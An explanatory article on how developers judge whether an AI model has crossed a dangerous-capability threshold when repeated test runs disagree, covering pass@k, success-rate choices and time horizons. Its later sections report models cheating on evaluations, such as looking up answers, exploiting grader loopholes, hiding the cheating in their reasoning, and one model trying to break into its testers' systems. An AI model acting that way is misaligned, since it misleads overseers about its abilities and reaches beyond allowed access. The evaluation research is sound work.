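# Deciding whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold when its test runs disagree

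## Threshold tests and why repeated runs disagree

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and some governments do the same. These abilities include breaking into computer networks, helping a novice make a biological weapon, and automating AI research. If a model's ability reaches a set threshold, the developer's own safety policy requires stronger protections. Testers usually give the model a task that stands in for the dangerous ability and see whether it succeeds. Often it succeeds on some tries and fails on others, and the developer still has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold.

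Repeated runs disagreed in an April 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, on The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for measuring multi-step attacks). The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to takeover of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours for it. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished it before. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

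Mythos Preview completed this attack three times, so it is hard to argue that the model can't carry it out. But a single run would more likely have failed than succeeded.

AISI stated its conclusion as a lower bound, saying the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it has access to the network. The test range had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result does not show how it would do against a well-defended target. But the model was still making progress when it hit the token limit, and AISI expects it would have gotten further with a higher limit. The score of 3 of 10 applies to one version of one model in one setup, and AISI later reported that a newer version managed 6 of 10.

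### From a threshold to a pass mark

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Twelve AI companies had published safety policies by December 2025, and nine of those policies contain capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess capability thresholds, and signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers based on what models can do.

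OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. A model at the "High" level would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" level would create a new kind of threat, and it needs safeguards during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

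On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security controls. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several weeks of delay to parts of the model's development and release, and a plan to give only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities at first. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with stronger protections, which its *Safety overview* (2026) ties directly to the Critical finding, and warned that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. A wrong judgment about the threshold can therefore let a dangerous model out without the safeguards it needs, or cause delay and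 friction for no benefit.

Thresholds worded this broadly don't specify a test. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes how developers design one. They work with specialists to write down how an attack might unfold, then identify the bottlenecks, the steps that stop most would-be attackers, and test whether the model removes them. Alternatively, they simulate a large part of the attack from end to end, which is roughly what The Last Ones does for a network intrusion. Developers often base the pass mark on how human experts perform. If a novice with the model's help still performs well below expert level on the key steps, they treat the bottleneck as intact. Where there is little direct evidence, specialists estimate the mark and add a safety margin. The Frontier Model Forum considers choosing the pass mark one of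 the hardest parts of the process.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests for a threshold concerning significant help to people with basic technical training in making or obtaining chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and using them. One test was a pair of long virology tasks. A score below 50% counted as evidence that the model was under the threshold, a score above 80% counted as evidence that it was over, and anything in between called for more evaluation. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task and 0.72 on the other. The 0.83 is the best score from five runs, and the 0.72 is a "pass@5", which credits the model if any of five runs succeeds. An average over single runs might have given a result in a different range, so a pass mark means little until the developer also specifies how many runs go into the score and how to combine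 them.

The two marks correspond to two kinds of test. A low score on a rule-out test shows that the model is below a threshold, and most of Anthropic's tests are of this kind. A rule-in test is harder, and a high score on it shows that the model is above the threshold. Anthropic expects "consistent, reliable performance" on rule-in tests, which typically involve trials with human participants. A high score on a rule-out test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but it means the test can't rule that out. Nor does a low score on a rule-in test show that a model is safe.

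Three successes in ten runs don't fit either kind of test well. They count against ruling the capability out, because the model did what it was supposed to be unable to do. But they are weak evidence for ruling it in, because a model that fails seven times in ten isn't performing consistently.

### Why identical runs differ

Language models write one token at a time, normally picking each token at random from a weighted list of candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, but runs can still differ in practice because computers round off numbers, and the rounding depends on details such as how a server splits up the work and which requests it handles together. A tiny difference in rounding can swap the two leading candidates.

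The test environment also adds variation. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six settings for memory and computing power. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limits than with the strictest ones. Crashes explain part of this difference, since technical faults affected 5.8% of tasks under the strictest limits and 0.5% without limits. But most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, and the larger gains came once the model had enough memory to try approaches it otherwise couldn't use. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of network traffic, though they did not measure this formally.

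Small disturbances like these matter mainly if they grow. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tracked their effects in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic checks on the model's fixes. They tested three models, each in two scaffolds (the software that lets a model run commands and read files) and at two temperature settings, for a total of twelve configurations. They ran each configuration on the full set ten times, for 60,000 runs in all.

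Across ten identical passes through the benchmark, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to 0 never narrowed the spread and sometimes widened it. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, a researcher needs about nine passes per system to detect a real difference of 2 points, and 36 to detect a difference of 1 point.

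They also measured where two runs on the same problem first diverge, and found that it happens early. For one model, the median was the fifth token at its normal temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. After that the runs drift further apart, because everything a model writes becomes part of the input for what it writes next. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, a model had to add a feature to Django, a widely used web framework. Its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. Then it planned to search for a particular piece of code in one run, and to check the source code more generally in the other. The narrower search led to a patch in the wrong place, which broke the program, while the broader one led to a correct fix.

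Longer tasks, such as a 32-step network attack, give runs more chances to diverge. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of models on office work in web applications, results varied most on complex jobs that span several applications and least on simple ones. The paper attributes this pattern to the number of decision points, since two runs can diverge at each one.

The spread of 2 to 6 points remains even after averaging over 500 problems, where good luck on one offsets bad luck on another. A single threshold task has no such averaging, so the same luck can make the difference between complete success and failure.

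### Three measures of the same runs

The success rate, written p, is the long-run share of runs that succeed under a fixed setup. Two other common measures follow from it. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If the runs are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

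The first formula is derived from the probability that every run fails. A run fails with probability 1 − p, so k runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With k = 1, both formulas reduce to p. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a system that succeeds 75% of the time and therefore passes three runs in a row only about 42% of the time. The guide recommends pass@k for tools where only one success matters and pass^k for products that users expect to work every time.

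For a model with a success rate of 0.3, the two measures separate quickly:

| Runs (k) | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.000006 |

With five runs, the model has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once and about a 0.2% chance of succeeding every time. Two people who agree about how the model behaves will therefore describe it as capable or hopeless depending on which number they report.

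The table treats p as known, but testers have only a count of successes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard estimator of pass@k for this case, which is the fraction of all possible sets of k recorded runs that include at least one success. Five runs can be chosen from ten in 252 ways. If three of the ten runs succeeded, 231 of those sets include at least one success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.92, while the formula with p = 0.3 gives 0.83. Ten runs still leave a lot of uncertainty, which statisticians express as a confidence interval.

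The formulas hold for a single task, not for an average over many. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, one system solved 34.4% of problems on a single try. From that average, the formulas give a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of about 0.5%, but the actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%. The estimates are wrong because the system solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never, and retries help little with either sort. A benchmark's pass@k therefore has to be calculated from the results on each problem. The Last Ones is a single task, so the formulas apply to it directly, as long as the runs are independent.

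The choice of measure can change the verdict on whether a model has crossed a threshold. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports a trial in which one system attempted the same 107 operations-research tasks three times. It solved 47 of them at least once but only 14 every time. In the hardest group of 34 tasks, it solved 11 at least once and 1 every time.

Test conditions can also change one measure while barely affecting the other. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models three times per task, then introduced faults into the models' tools. Pass@3 stayed about the same, while pass^3 fell by up to 24 points. The models still solved about as many tasks at least once, but they solved fewer on all three runs.

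### What the rate is, and what rate counts

People who disagree about whether 3 successes in 10 runs put a model over a threshold may disagree about the model's success rate, about what rate should count as crossing, or both. More runs help answer the first question but can't settle the second. If AISI had run The Last Ones ten thousand times and established that the rate was exactly 30%, people could still disagree about whether a 30% chance of taking over a network is enough to require stronger safeguards. The answer depends on things outside the test, such as what the attacker loses when an attempt fails and how much damage a successful one does.

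The written thresholds give little help in deciding how often a model must succeed to cross them. OpenAI's Critical level is defined by what a model "can" do, with no mention of how often. Meta's policy is more specific. One of its biological scenarios, reproduced in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes low- and moderate-skill groups who can "consistently" execute complex laboratory protocols, but the passage doesn't specify what share of attempts would count as consistent.

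Developers and researchers have approached the problem in five main ways. Some count any success, because a model that has done the task has shown that it can. Others go by typical performance, so a model that fails most of its runs has not crossed the threshold. A third approach allows the model as many attempts as a real attacker would get, so the right k depends on the attacker. A fourth is for developers to act before a model reaches the threshold, so that safeguards are already in place if results are mixed. The fifth treats test scores as one input to a wider judgement, in which expert assessment and other evidence can outweigh any single score.

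## The view that one success is enough

On the strictest of the five views, a model crosses a capability threshold once it completes the threshold task in any run. If The Last Ones were the threshold task, Claude Mythos Preview would have crossed the first time it completed the attack, and its seven failed runs would not change the verdict.

The argument for this view is that successes and failures are different kinds of evidence. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a completed task "conclusively establishes" that the model has the ability. A success therefore sets a lower bound on that ability. A failed run sets no upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out the best the model can do. With better prompts or tools, the model might later succeed at the same task.

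Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. In one benchmark it exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% of the bugs on a single attempt and all of them when it could retry. Anyone who had relied on the first success rate would have badly underestimated the model.

Some failures are weak evidence about ability. METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines separate "spurious" failures from real ones. A failure is spurious if a bug cut off the instructions, if the model refused on ethical grounds, or if it submitted an answer unchecked with most of its token budget left. It is real if, for example, the model reasoned wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR lets testers fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. It calls these guidelines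 informed guesses and has not tested the categories by experiment. But if even two or three of the failures in a set of ten are spurious, the raw success rate is too low.

There is also the scale of use. Testers make tens or thousands of attempts, while the public may send a released model billions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied prompts designed to extract instructions for dangerous chemicals and biological substances. For each prompt they estimated the probability that a response would contain the harmful content, and many prompts had a probability below 1% but above zero. If the probabilities for n requests are p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful response is

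1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose every request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful response. A test of 1,000 requests would then produce none about 90% of the time, yet 100,000 requests from the public would almost certainly produce at least one. Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast part of this risk by extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts in a small sample. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Their requests are short and cheap, though. A full network attack can use 100 million tokens, so far fewer people will try one thousands of times, and how many attempts a real attacker gets is a separate question.

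### Thresholds that a single success can meet

Some published thresholds require only one success. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic sets one biology threshold that a model reaches by succeeding fully on at least one of ten targets. It also describes any success on a group of four network attack challenges as significant because the challenges resemble real operations so closely. Anthropic gave the model 30 tries at each of its cyber challenges, and it included the scores of every version it had tested during training in the evidence for its decision.

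Anthropic did not treat "significant" results as decisive, however. Claude Opus 4 solved two of the four network challenges, including the first that any Claude model had solved without assistance, but Anthropic still concluded that it posed no catastrophic cyber risk. Anthropic also discounted a single success in its tests of AI research ability. One task was to train a four-legged robot to move, and a score of 1 counted as a pass. One run scored 1.25, but the others generally scored well below 1, and Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work.

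Google reached a similar verdict in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its report on that model family. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best attempts at two machine learning tasks beat human experts' best solutions, but its average was below the human baseline. Google declared that the model had reached none of the company's critical capability levels. Other testers publish both kinds of figure and leave the choice to the reader. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's outside test of the OpenAI model, reports that the model had an average success rate of 59% on one set of cyber scenarios and solved 20 of the 22 challenges in another set at least once.

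### Searching for the worst case

The view is easiest to defend for unsafe behavior, where a single event can itself be the harm. In *BARC-Bench*, Li, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave models 110 ordinary office tasks with hidden ways to go wrong, such as scheduling a meeting about an employee's departure without revealing the news on a shared calendar. Each model attempted each task five times. Li and colleagues count a task as safe only if all five attempts avoid a violation, because even one violation can do irreversible damage. By this measure, GPT-6 Astra was safe on 72.7% of tasks and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 9.1%.

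Small tests easily miss such events. In one case from *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a model did irreversible damage in 5 of 32 runs of a task and completed it properly in the other 27. At that rate, a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and a set of ten runs would miss it 18% of the time.

*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) proposes searching an agent's likely courses of action instead of relying on samples. Its program, BOA, extends the model's output a few tokens at a time and follows several continuations at each point, building a tree. When a branch calls a tool, BOA runs the tool and continues from the result. A second model judges whether each branch is safe. BOA first explores many different openings, then concentrates on the branches most likely to turn unsafe.

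It also needs a rule for dropping branches that are too improbable to matter. A fixed cutoff would not work, because the probability of any exact sequence of tokens shrinks exponentially with its length. Lin and colleagues use a relative one instead. A course n tokens long stays in the search if its probability is at least

τ(n) = ε × L(n)

where L(n) is the expected probability of the first n tokens of a run, and ε is a small number chosen by the tester, called the likelihood budget. The result is a safety score, defined as the probability of all the safe courses within the budget divided by the probability of all the courses within it. A score of 1 means that every course above the cutoff is safe.

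Lin and colleagues tested BOA on 72 prompts with four small or mid-sized open models. Searches averaged two to six minutes per prompt. The score in these experiments is the share of explored courses that the judge labels safe. On some of the prompts, all four models had looked safe in a single run that always took the most likely token, but BOA still found unsafe courses. Llama-3.1 70B, which did well on these prompts, averaged 0.88. Because BOA steers its search toward unsafe courses, a low score may overstate how often the agent would misbehave in ordinary use.

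BOA measures unsafe behavior, not capability. A tester could in principle use the same method to look for successful attacks, but the judge would then be guiding the model toward promising branches, and the model would not have that help on its own. The likelihood budget is still relevant to capability, because a program that picks words at random has some minute chance of typing out a working attack, and nobody would call that an ability. So anyone who holds that one success is enough needs to set a minimum probability for a success to count.

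### The verdict depends on the number of runs

The "at least one" rule does contain a floor, but the testing budget sets it. Suppose a developer has six threshold tasks, gives the model ten runs at each, and treats any success as crossing the threshold. If the model succeeds in 2% of runs on every task, the chance of at least one success in the 60 runs is 1 − 0.98^60, or about 70%. The same model gets very different results under other budgets:

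| Tasks | Runs per task | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 18% |
| 6 | 3 | 30% |
| 6 | 10 | 70% |
| 6 | 30 | 97% |

Two honest testers could reach opposite verdicts on this model because one of them could afford more test runs. A developer that wants to avoid stronger safeguards also has an incentive to test less, since that improves its chances of avoiding them.

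A defender of the view can reply that the larger test gave the right result, because the model does succeed in 2% of runs and the tester who made one run missed it. This is a fair answer to whether the ability exists. But it means that no number of failures could show that a model is below the threshold, and that weaker and weaker models will cross it as testing gets cheaper and testers make more runs.

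With 10 runs, a model has an even chance of triggering the "at least one" rule if its success rate is 6.7%. With 60 runs the figure is 1.1%, and with 300 it is 0.2%. A developer that adopts this rule therefore sets a threshold on the success rate, whether or not it means to, and that threshold falls as the number of runs rises.

### When the one success is not real

One success is enough only if it is valid, and a lone success among many failures is the result most susceptible to error. METR's guidelines list very high variation between runs as a warning sign. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point task could result from an ambiguous task, software that sometimes crashes, or lucky guesses that score well. Luck is less of a concern on long tasks, since no model will complete a 32-step network attack by guessing.

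Shortcuts are a bigger problem. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own test logs for them in late 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved three hacking puzzles, in which the model has to find a secret string, by finding the string or a walkthrough online. CAISI had also left one of the secret strings in a configuration file, where models found it. In another test, GPT-4o was supposed to bring down a server by exploiting a particular software flaw. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the automatic grader counted this as a success.

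Anthropic had a similar problem with some of its computational biology tasks. The tasks were meant to test whether models could do the analysis, but models could score very highly by looking up published results or recalling them from training.

Even rare errors of this kind can decide the outcome under an "at least one" rule. CAISI found that on 5 of 498 coding problems, about 1%, OpenAI's o4-mini had passed the tests without properly fixing the software. If false successes occurred at that rate in the 60-run test above, a model with no real ability would have a 45% chance of crossing the threshold.

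Newer models have made this harder to ignore. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the UK's AISI checked for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The result depended mainly on how METR treated cheating. It was about 11 hours with cheating runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR considers neither figure reliable.

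Cheating can still be evidence of some other dangerous ability. In one AISI test that a setup mistake had made impossible to solve, the model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The run didn't show the skill under test, but it would still concern a security team.

### Repairing the rule

Three changes address most of these objections. The first is to fix the number of tasks and runs, and the rules for excluding a run, before testing starts. Testers then can't stop early to avoid a success or continue until they get one. METR adds that testers' discretion over which runs to exclude or redo should never lower the total score. The number still needs a justification. A developer that commits to 60 runs has committed to reacting at a success rate of around 1%, and it should be able to explain why that is the right rate.

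The second fix is to read the transcript of every success. This is quick when there are only one or two, but searching a whole benchmark for cheating is slow, and CAISI warns that spot checks may miss it. CAISI uses AI reviewers to flag suspicious runs for people to examine, and found that the reviewers were more reliable when they could compare a run with the intended solution. Asking the model is a poor substitute because, in AISI's experiments, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a template for arguing that an AI system lacks dangerous cyber abilities, recommends an independent review of the transcripts.

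The third is to repeat the success. In the example above, requiring two successes in the 60 runs would cut the chance of a false alarm from 45% to 12%, but it would also cut the chance of catching the model with a real 2% success rate from 70% to 34%. A failure to repeat the success wouldn't prove that the first one was false, because this model would need about 114 more runs for a 90% chance of succeeding again. Repetition also does little to guard against a flaw in the task. CAISI found that several models had exploited the same loopholes, so a second success may come from the same shortcut as the first.

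It is often better to test the result again than to run the model again. If a model has written a working attack, testers can launch it against a clean copy of the target with a different secret string, which immediately shows whether the model relied on a leaked answer. The most convincing successes are discoveries that nobody had made before, because no answer key existed that could have leaked. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them.

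With these changes, the view is sound for rule-out tests. A checked success disproves the claim that the model cannot do the task, however many later runs fail. A developer that relied on that claim to justify weaker safeguards has to find another argument or strengthen the safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra.

The view is much weaker for ruling a capability in. Barnett and Thiergart themselves caution that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another. A single success also gives little evidence of how often the model would succeed. Someone has to decide what success rate is dangerous before anyone can choose the number of runs, and a single success doesn't help with that decision.

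## The view that typical performance is what counts

On this view, testers judge a pass/fail task by the success rate and a graded task by the mean or median score. By that standard, Claude Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold on The Last Ones, because it failed in seven of its ten attempts. The three completed attacks count toward its success rate, but they don't by themselves show that it crossed the threshold.

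Extra runs don't push an average upward, which is an advantage over the "at least one" rule. A model that succeeds 2% of the time will average about 2% over a thousand runs or ten thousand, and the extra runs only make the estimate more precise. Developers with small and large testing budgets should therefore get similar averages, and a developer can't expect to lower its score by testing less.

### Thresholds that describe dependable work

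Some thresholds describe a job, and doing a job requires consistent performance. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. A person who got experiments right once in ten attempts would not keep that job for long. A lower threshold concerns software tasks that take 2 to 8 hours. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 interprets it as reliably completing a majority of those tasks, which no single run can show.

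Anthropic built one of its tests around this idea. The test is a set of scaled-down research projects, and a weighted average below 0.6 rules out the researcher threshold, because a model that can't do most of the projects would fall short of an entry-level researcher. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440, and Anthropic suspects the older model did better partly because the prompts had been tuned for it, so a low average can also result from the test's setup.

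In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This was a company goal, but a safety threshold could easily use the same words. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). Whether 35% is good enough for an intern depends on how much help one expects an intern to need.

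The research group Epoch AI used a stricter standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, used real tasks from Epoch's own work to test six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability. None of the six met the standard that Epoch sets for employees.

Averages also make sense when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a set of "creative biology" questions, a rough proxy for the unusual knowledge needed to engineer biological agents. The model's mean score was 0.45. Taking the best of 30 answers to each question raised it to 0.81. Anthropic considers the mean more faithful, because the answers are hard to verify and an attacker with 30 of them wouldn't know which were correct. An attacker who picked one at random would, on average, get the mean score.

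### Harm that needs several stages

Unreliability also compounds across the stages of a task. Suppose an attack has five stages, a failure at any stage ends it, and a model succeeds at each stage 80% of the time, independently of the others. The model's chance of completing all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. This is the pass^k formula with stages in place of runs.

| Success rate per stage | 5 stages | 10 stages | 32 stages |
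|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 19% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 72% |

A test of one stage can therefore make a model look far more dangerous than it is. A model that passes such a test four times in five would almost never finish a 32-stage attack.

If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were independent and equally hard, a model would have to succeed at each step about 96% of the time to finish the attack in 3 runs out of 10, and about 99.7% of the time to finish it in 9 out of 10.

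In real stages, some steps are harder than others. A model could also score 3 out of 10 by passing 31 steps every time and failing the remaining one seven times in ten. This model would be more worrying, because a person who helped it past the hard step would raise its chance of success from 30% to near certainty.

Many stages also allow a second try. If the model in the five-stage example can repeat each failed stage once, its success rate per stage rises from 80% to 96%, and its chance of finishing rises from 33% to 82%. The multiplication argument is strongest when a failed stage cannot be repeated, for instance because the failure alerts the defenders or uses up scarce material.

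Anthropic draws a similar distinction among its cyber tests. For attacks that exploit software on a remote server, it thinks consistent success is probably a minimum requirement, partly because real systems resist repeated intrusion attempts. For web applications, where attackers can practice locally and failures matter less, it thinks even a moderate success rate could meaningfully help attackers.

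### Claude Opus 4 by its average and by its best

Three of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4's ability to work autonomously show how much the choice of measure matters. One used 42 problems from SWE-bench Verified that were each estimated to take more than an hour. To pass, the model had to solve more than 21 of them (50%) on average over ten runs. It averaged 16.6.

In another test, the model had to speed up a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. An expert's solution ran 4 times as fast as the original, and the model's average speedup had to match that. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of 2.99 times, although its best was above 4. In the third test, the model had to train a four-legged robot, and only one run passed.

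| Test | Pass mark | Judged by the average | Judged by the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard SWE-bench problems | more than 21 of 42 | below (16.6) | unclear |
| Language-model training | 4× speedup | below (2.99×) | above (over 4×) |
| Quadruped control | 1 | below (most runs well under 1) | above (1.25) |

The SWE-bench entry is unclear because Anthropic published only the average. If each problem counted as solved after one success in ten runs, the total could be as low as 17, if the model solved nearly the same problems every time, or as high as 42. Bjarnason and colleagues found that allowing five tries instead of one raised a system's score on the full benchmark by about half. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 40% on the benchmark's harder set, so it might well have passed the 50% mark under the one-success rule.

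Judging by the best result can also hide differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4, the weaker model that Anthropic released at the same time, averaged a speedup of 1.88 times on the training task, but its best result also exceeded 4 times, so the two models would have received the same verdict.

For one task, Anthropic reported the best score instead of an average. The model had to write software that helps a weaker model do better at a text-based problem, and its best score was 0.625 against a pass mark of 0.9. Since the best run fell short, the average did too, so the choice of measure doesn't affect the verdict. A developer can therefore check the best run first and debate averages only if it passes.

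For the training task, the average is hard to defend as a measure of what the model could contribute. Because a program's speed is easy to measure, a laboratory that wanted faster training code would run the model several times and keep the fastest correct program, so its result would be close to the best run. Anthropic's reason for preferring the mean on the biology questions doesn't apply here. The average is more informative about whether the model could hold the researcher's job, since much of a researcher's work can't be judged by timing a program.

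### Which success rate counts as "can do"

Anyone who judges by typical performance also has to choose a success rate, and testers have chosen very different ones. Anthropic uses 50% for SWE-bench and 20% for a data deduplication test in the same set. METR publishes its time horizons at both 50% and 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* focuses on 80%.

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a method in which testers group tasks by difficulty, plot the model's success rate at each level, and find the level where the curve crosses a rate they chose beforehand. The method works with any rate, and the example uses 10%.

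METR's time horizons show what this choice does, because they put the answer in hours. METR starts with about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It times skilled people on them and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or uses an estimate where it has no successful attempt. The model then tries each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks graded on a scale, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) sets the pass mark at a score that represents human performance. METR then fits a curve to the results:

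success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives METR's time horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, as 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 1. At Irregular's example rate of 10%, the same curve gives a horizon of about 8.6 hours, though this extrapolates far from the curve's midpoint. A tester could therefore use the same set of runs to describe the model as able to do 15-minute, one-hour or full-day tasks.

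The choice of success rate could easily change the verdict. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. If a threshold referred to "two-hour software tasks", GPT-5 would be over it at the 50% rate and far below it at the 80% rate.

The gap is wider still for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon is about 12 hours at 50% success and little more than one hour at 80%. Multiplying success rates across stages doesn't account for a gap this wide. If the model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or nearly four hours.

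Part of the explanation is that the model occasionally fails very short tasks, which flattens the whole fitted curve. To test this effect, METR (2026) counted every task under 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9. It fell despite the better results because the curve was steeper without the failures on short tasks.

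### How firm the horizons are

A developer that wrote a time horizon into a threshold would need to know the horizon's level fairly precisely, which isn't possible for the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves changes the model's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the 50% horizon to just over 7 hours.

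The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in them as large as the usual difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, while difficulty rises almost steadily outside that range. If a model succeeds about 80% of the time on tasks throughout that range, a tiny change in its results could move its 80% horizon from 2 minutes to 30.

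These tests are now largely too easy for the newest models. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

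AISI has run into the same limit. It caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which understates what models can do but keeps their results comparable. Under that cap, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview then completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, each estimated at over 8 hours, on every attempt. Whether "can do" means 10%, 50% or 80% no longer matters for those six tasks, but it still matters for The Last Ones, where the newer version of that model succeeded in 6 of 10 runs.

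### Typical of what, and for whom

Statistics alone cannot determine which success rate to use. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, they would have to be very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The 50% mark is convenient because it is the middle of the curve. These are good reasons when tracking progress, but they have nothing to do with how much harm a model could cause. Irregular says that the tester's chosen rate determines what counts as a reasonable ability, and it leaves the question of danger to separate work on how attacks might unfold.

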